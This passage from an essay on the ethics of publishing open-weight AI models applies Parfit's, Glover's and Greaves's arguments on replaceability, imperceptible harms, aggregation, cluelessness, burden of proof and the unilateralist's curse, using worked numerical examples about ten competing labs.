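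1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%

A lab that publishes therefore raises the chance of the harm from 61% to 100%. If each of the others had a 50% chance of publishing, the lab would raise the chance of the harm by only about 0.2 percentage points. So the excuse depends on evidence about rivals' plans, and companies that use the excuse rarely offer any.

But if the other nine labs will certainly publish, the argument rests on the third premise, which Parfit (1984) rejects in *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither person made a difference, given what the other did, but Parfit argues that both acted wrongly because together they killed him. He holds responsible the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If ten labs publish and any one release would have been enough to cause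 the harm, that group is all ten, and no lab is excused because the other nine also published.

Parfit's poison cases show when acting second is an excuse. X poisons a man, and Y kills him painlessly before the poison takes effect. If Y would have killed him anyway, X and Y are both responsible. If Y acts only because the man is already dying, and saves somebody else's life by doing so, X is the real murderer and Y does nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a lab has a good defence if it publishes a useful model only because a rival's equally dangerous one is already out, but not if it always meant to publish, even if the rival published first. Outsiders can seldom tell which is the case. The defence also requires the second model to add no harm of its own, and Williams and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that this condition is usually met.

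If a lab's harms are replaceable because other labs would have caused them anyway, its benefits can be replaceable for the same reason. In another of Parfit's cases, four people are enough to work a lift that will save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person does no good by joining them, but could save ten other people elsewhere. Similarly, a lab whose model is interchangeable with nine others can't take credit for money its users would have saved with a rival's model, and its engineers might do more good on another project.

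Some people would refuse to take part in wrongdoing whatever the outcome. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but doubts that it makes their choices right, since their refusal may harm others. A careful lab could cause such harm by withholding a filtered model if that left users with a rival's unfiltered one.

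### Harm sooner and harm at all

People who argue from replaceability often treat harm that would have come later as if it would have come at the same time anyway. Suppose the ten labs publish one month apart, starting in January, and criminals do $2 million of damage a month from the first release onwards. If only the January lab had held back, the damage would have started in February, sparing victims $2 million. If any other lab alone had held back, nothing would have changed. If all ten had held back, victims would have been spared $72 million over three years, so anyone who considers each lab's decision only on its own has to conclude that nobody caused $70 million of that damage.

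Harm still matters when a release only makes it happen sooner. Everyone dies eventually, but killing is still wrong because of the time it takes away. A delay can also prevent some harm altogether, because a company that fixes its software before a model comes out is no longer vulnerable to that attack. One month may not help defenders much, but a delay as long as the usual lag between closed and open models could help a good deal. "Someone would have released it by the summer" is at best a partial defence, because the developer is still responsible for harm in the months before the summer and for attacks that better-prepared defenders would have stopped.

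### Harms too small to notice

In the ten-lab example, the nine later releases added nothing to the damage. In practice, each release may add a little, such as a few more scam messages or slightly less trust in photographs, and a developer may think its share is too small to matter.

Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. In the first week, each bandit takes one villager's plate. Some of them then doubt that this is right, so the next week each takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, so each bandit can now claim to have harmed no one. But each still eats 100 beans, as much as one villager's lunch, and the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that if 100 similar acts add up to a noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it.

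In Parfit's version, 1,000 torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of 1,000 victims by too little to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit thinks each torturer adds a large total amount of pain, spread over 1,000 people. But he prefers to argue that each acts wrongly by joining a group that together causes great suffering, because this argument should also persuade people who deny that pain can get worse without the victim noticing.

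The two explanations differ on whether a torturer also acts wrongly when he works alone on victims already in pain from natural causes. Parfit is inclined to think he does. Glover is inclined to think the act is not wrong in a milder case, where one person uses electricity during a shortage while everyone else saves it.

In the last section's invented example, the time people lose to checking messages and pictures because of open models is worth $87 million a year. If ten developers were equally responsible, each would cause $8.7 million of that loss, or 0.06 seconds a week for each of a billion people. On Glover's principle, each developer would still have done $8.7 million of harm. The developers also can't compare themselves to the lone torturer, because the rest of the distrust comes largely from other people's decisions, including those of closed companies, and not from nature.

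The same reasoning applies to small benefits. Parfit imagines 1,000 people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for 1,000 wounded men. Each pint gives each man only an extra thousandth of a pint, yet everyone with a pint clearly ought to contribute. A saving of a few cents on a software bill counts in the same way, and many such savings can add up to a large sum.

### Small savings and grave harms

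Whether such a sum can outweigh terrible harm to a few people is a separate question. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models saved customers between $350 million and $1.23 billion in 2025. Spread evenly across 100 million people, those savings would be between $3.50 and $12.30 each. The harm falls on people like Olivia, who was abused as a child and has to live with the fact that strangers can still turn that abuse into new images.

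A utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses, so must put a dollar value on what happened to her. Greenblatt valued a death at up to $10 million. If each victim's suffering were also valued at $10 million, the harm to 123 victims would cancel the highest estimate of the savings. At $1 million each, it would take 1,230 victims. The utilitarian answer could go either way, because nobody has a defensible value for the suffering or a count of the victims.

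Rights-based views don't add up harms and benefits across people. One such view is contractualism, which treats morality as "duties we owe to one another", in the words of The New York Review of Books. T. M. Scanlon's version tests a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and doesn't let people object by pointing to how many of them would bear a burden. On this test, Olivia's complaint prevails however many customers there are, because it is far stronger than any single customer's complaint about losing $12.30.

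In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) thinks this ban on adding up different people's claims goes too far. Suppose doctors can give either one person 20 more years of life or a thousand other people five more years each. If claims are compared one at a time, the doctors should help the one person, and the others lose 5,000 years in total. Parfit argues that the thousand could reasonably reject a principle with that result.

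Limited aggregation is a compromise in which the number of people matters only when their claims are comparably serious. Five years of life is a serious claim even beside 20, so the thousand take priority. If a million people could instead gain one hour each, the total would be about 114 years, but the single person would take priority because an hour is trivial beside 20 years. Saving a few dollars on a software bill is more like gaining an hour. On this view, savings alone could never outweigh what happened to Olivia, but protecting hospitals from an attack might, because patients who miss urgent treatment also have grave claims.

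The compromise has to draw a line between serious and trivial claims, and any such line looks arbitrary. Twenty years is comparable to 15, 15 to ten, and so on down to an hour, but 20 years is not comparable to an hour. Even so, the compromise fits most people's judgement of both medical examples better than the utilitarian or the contractualist view does. It also shows a need for better evidence of serious benefits from open models, because the best-documented gains are financial, and those carry little weight under this view unless they prevent real hardship.

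Defenders of contractualism and limited aggregation still have to explain how the victim's claim applies to the developer. The person who makes an abuse image violates Olivia's rights directly, while the developer of the original image model only made the violation possible. Many people think that enabling a wrong is less serious than committing it, though Glover is sceptical of the related idea that letting harm happen is less bad than doing it. The developer is more to blame when the misuse is foreseeable and precautions are easy to take. By now, anyone who publishes an image model can foresee that people will use it to make sexual images of real people.

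The risk from deepfakes falls almost entirely on women, and a woman can be a victim without ever having gained anything from an open model. This weakens a comparison that defenders of openness could make with roads, which societies build knowing that drivers will kill people, because nearly everyone at risk from traffic also benefits from roads.

In many cases, developers and governments don't have to choose between keeping the savings and limiting the abuse. The savings Nagle and Yue describe came from language models, while the abuse images come from image and video models. A developer therefore can't use those savings to justify an image model, and strict rules for image models would leave nearly all of the savings in place. The trade-off arises only for models that generate both text and images or video, or when a government treats all open-weight models alike.

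### When nobody can foresee the effects

Parfit's arguments about small effects also apply to small chances. If every part of a nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, engineers would be wrong to ignore that chance, because there are many parts and many days. A change of 1 in 80,000 in the risk of human extinction therefore isn't too small to matter. But nobody knows whether open models raise the risk by that much or lower it.

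James Lenman argued in 2000 that ignorance of this kind undermines any theory that judges acts by their results. Such a theory can't guide us, he reasoned, because we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows his title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that unknown effects give no reason for or against anything, so the effects we can foresee still determine what we should do. Lenman thought it sophistry to treat total ignorance as if it were knowledge that nothing important would follow. The post answers that ignorance should make people anxious and keen to find out more, but needn't change what they do.

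*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) explains when that reply works. If I stop to help an old lady across the road, I delay other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are conceived. What those children do will matter far more than the help I gave. These effects don't actually cancel out. In a simple model where each is equally likely to be good or bad, the expected size of their total grows with the square root of their number, so 100 times as many effects leave a total about ten times as large. But they cancel out in expectation, because for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks we can safely ignore it.

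The cancelling relies on a principle of indifference, under which we give two possibilities equal probability when we have no more evidence for one than for the other. Applied carelessly, the principle leads to contradictory probabilities. If I take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the chance that it is red could be one in two (red or not red) or one in ten (if there are ten colours). Greaves thinks a restricted version must still be right in cases like the old lady's. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, accepts that we can't defend the principle independently, but argues that practical reasoning can't do without it.

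The principle doesn't help with what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to be good, and others to expect them to be bad, but no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, which could matter more than the lives saved. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would not, and the arguments on each side aren't symmetrical.

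An open release has effects of both types. Kimi K3 changed the working day of many engineers, and so presumably who met whom, but nobody needs to worry about that. Whether it sped up the AI race is a case of complex cluelessness. After R1, OpenAI promised to bring launches forward, which is a reason to expect acceleration. But closed labs also lose revenue to free models, which could slow them down. These reasons rest on different mechanisms and evidence, so a developer can't assume that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails, but concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks, which would make that assumption even less safe.

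An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose the foreseeable benefits of a release are worth 10 units. The release will also either speed up the race, which costs 100 units, or slow it down, which gains 100. If *p* is the chance that it speeds up the race:

expected value = 10 + 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 110 − 200*p*

At *p* = 0.5 the race effects cancel out and the release is worth 10. But if the evidence is consistent with any value of *p* from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected value could be anything from +30 to −30. Greaves considers three rules for someone who can't narrow the range.

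| Rule | When an option is permissible | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No other option is better on every estimate | The lab may publish or withhold |
| Restrictive | No other option is better on any estimate | Neither choice is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Definitely so only if it passes the test on every estimate | No definite answer for either choice |

Greaves tentatively prefers the supervaluational rule because it best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, but it gives a lab no guidance on what to do. The liberal rule is easier to follow. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) finds that a permissive rule of this sort conflicts with many of effective altruists' rankings of the most important causes. Similarly, under the liberal rule a lab could publish and a critic could campaign against publication, and neither could show that the other was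 being unreasonable.

Research could narrow the range, however. If researchers showed that *p* was no higher than 0.5, every estimate in the example would support release, even if the exact figure remained unknown. A lab can also look for choices where the foreseeable effects clearly matter more than the race, such as publishing a small model far behind the frontier. Greaves notes that governments deciding on a war and people choosing a career face the same sort of uncertainty, and most of them manage by using their judgement. AI developers can do the same, provided they admit that they are making a judgement.

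### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, the answer depends on who has to prove their case. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when there is confident evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It reasons that society doesn't restrict speech, groceries or electricity because of speculation, and that banks, social media companies and DNA suppliers can stop some misuse after a model is released. It also warns that if the best models stay closed, everyone else will depend on a few companies for an essential technology.

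The article's August 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" has become hard to defend for hacking, now that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on a browser's code.

The case also depends on evidence of harm arriving in time to be useful. It might for fraud, but it almost certainly won't for pandemics, since even a thousand years without one would barely rule out a yearly risk of 0.3%. A government that waited for confident evidence would in practice permit every release until a disaster happened. *Beyond the Binary* argues instead that developers should demonstrate safety before they publish. But nobody can demonstrate that a yearly risk is below 0.3% either, so a strict version of that rule would forbid every powerful open model.

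The best argument for caution is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. How much this matters depends on what the developer could learn by waiting. Suppose there is a 90% chance that publishing a model's weights will do $100 million of net good a year for three years, and a 10% chance that it will do $500 million of net harm a year. If the developer publishes at once, the expected result is:

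0.9 × $300 million − 0.1 × $1,500 million = $120 million

If six months of testing would reveal the truth, the developer could publish only if the model proved safe:

0.9 × $250 million = $225 million

At a 10% chance of harm, waiting is clearly better. At 2%, publishing at once would be better, because it would be worth $264 million and waiting $245 million. The two are equal at about 3.2%. If the tests revealed nothing, waiting would only postpone both the benefits and the harms, lowering the expected value at a 10% chance of harm from $120 million to $100 million. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay only while testers are still learning something. Offering the model as a service in the meantime would reduce the cost of waiting, because most users could get some of the benefit.

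Delaying the release of open weights can also harm people. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, Hugging Face might have taken longer to investigate its breach. Somebody may die because a discovery that depended on open weights came a year late, and publishing the weights later would not undo that death. We can't identify these victims as we can those of a deepfake, but that is no reason to count them for less. Dependence on a few companies could also become hard to reverse if it lasted long.

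### Ten labs and one mistake

Caution is harder when many developers can act separately. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose all ten labs have a model whose release would do more harm than good. They all mean well, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

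The most optimistic lab in effect decides for everyone whether a model is released. *Beyond the Binary* describes this situation in practice, where one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Giving every lab a veto would create the opposite problem. If each lab had a 10% chance of opposing a beneficial release, there would be a 65% chance that at least one blocked it. The table compares these rules with a majority vote.

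| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of withholding a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one lab may publish | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

A majority vote is far more accurate than either extreme. Labs can benefit from this without a formal vote. A lab that wants to publish when nine others have decided not to can treat their decisions as evidence that publishing would do harm. If it began by thinking harm and benefit equally likely, and every lab is right 90% of the time, the odds that it is mistaken are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

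Those odds are unrealistically high because the example assumes that the labs make their mistakes independently. Real labs read the same benchmark results and share many beliefs. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% under any of the three rules, and the other labs' decisions would provide no evidence. Labs may also hold back for reasons unrelated to safety. A company that sells access to a closed model profits from withholding the weights, while a follower may profit from publishing, so their decisions reflect their business interests as well as the risk.

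Independent testers would be less biased than a vote among competitors. AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a written explanation of the decision, which is close to what Amodei wants. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. This will probably happen often with the most capable models, because it is hard to rule out a rare disaster. A short delay makes sense if further tests are likely to reveal something about hacking or biological weapons. Once tests stop producing new information, a developer needs another reason to keep the model closed, such as a risk that is too high even on the existing evidence.
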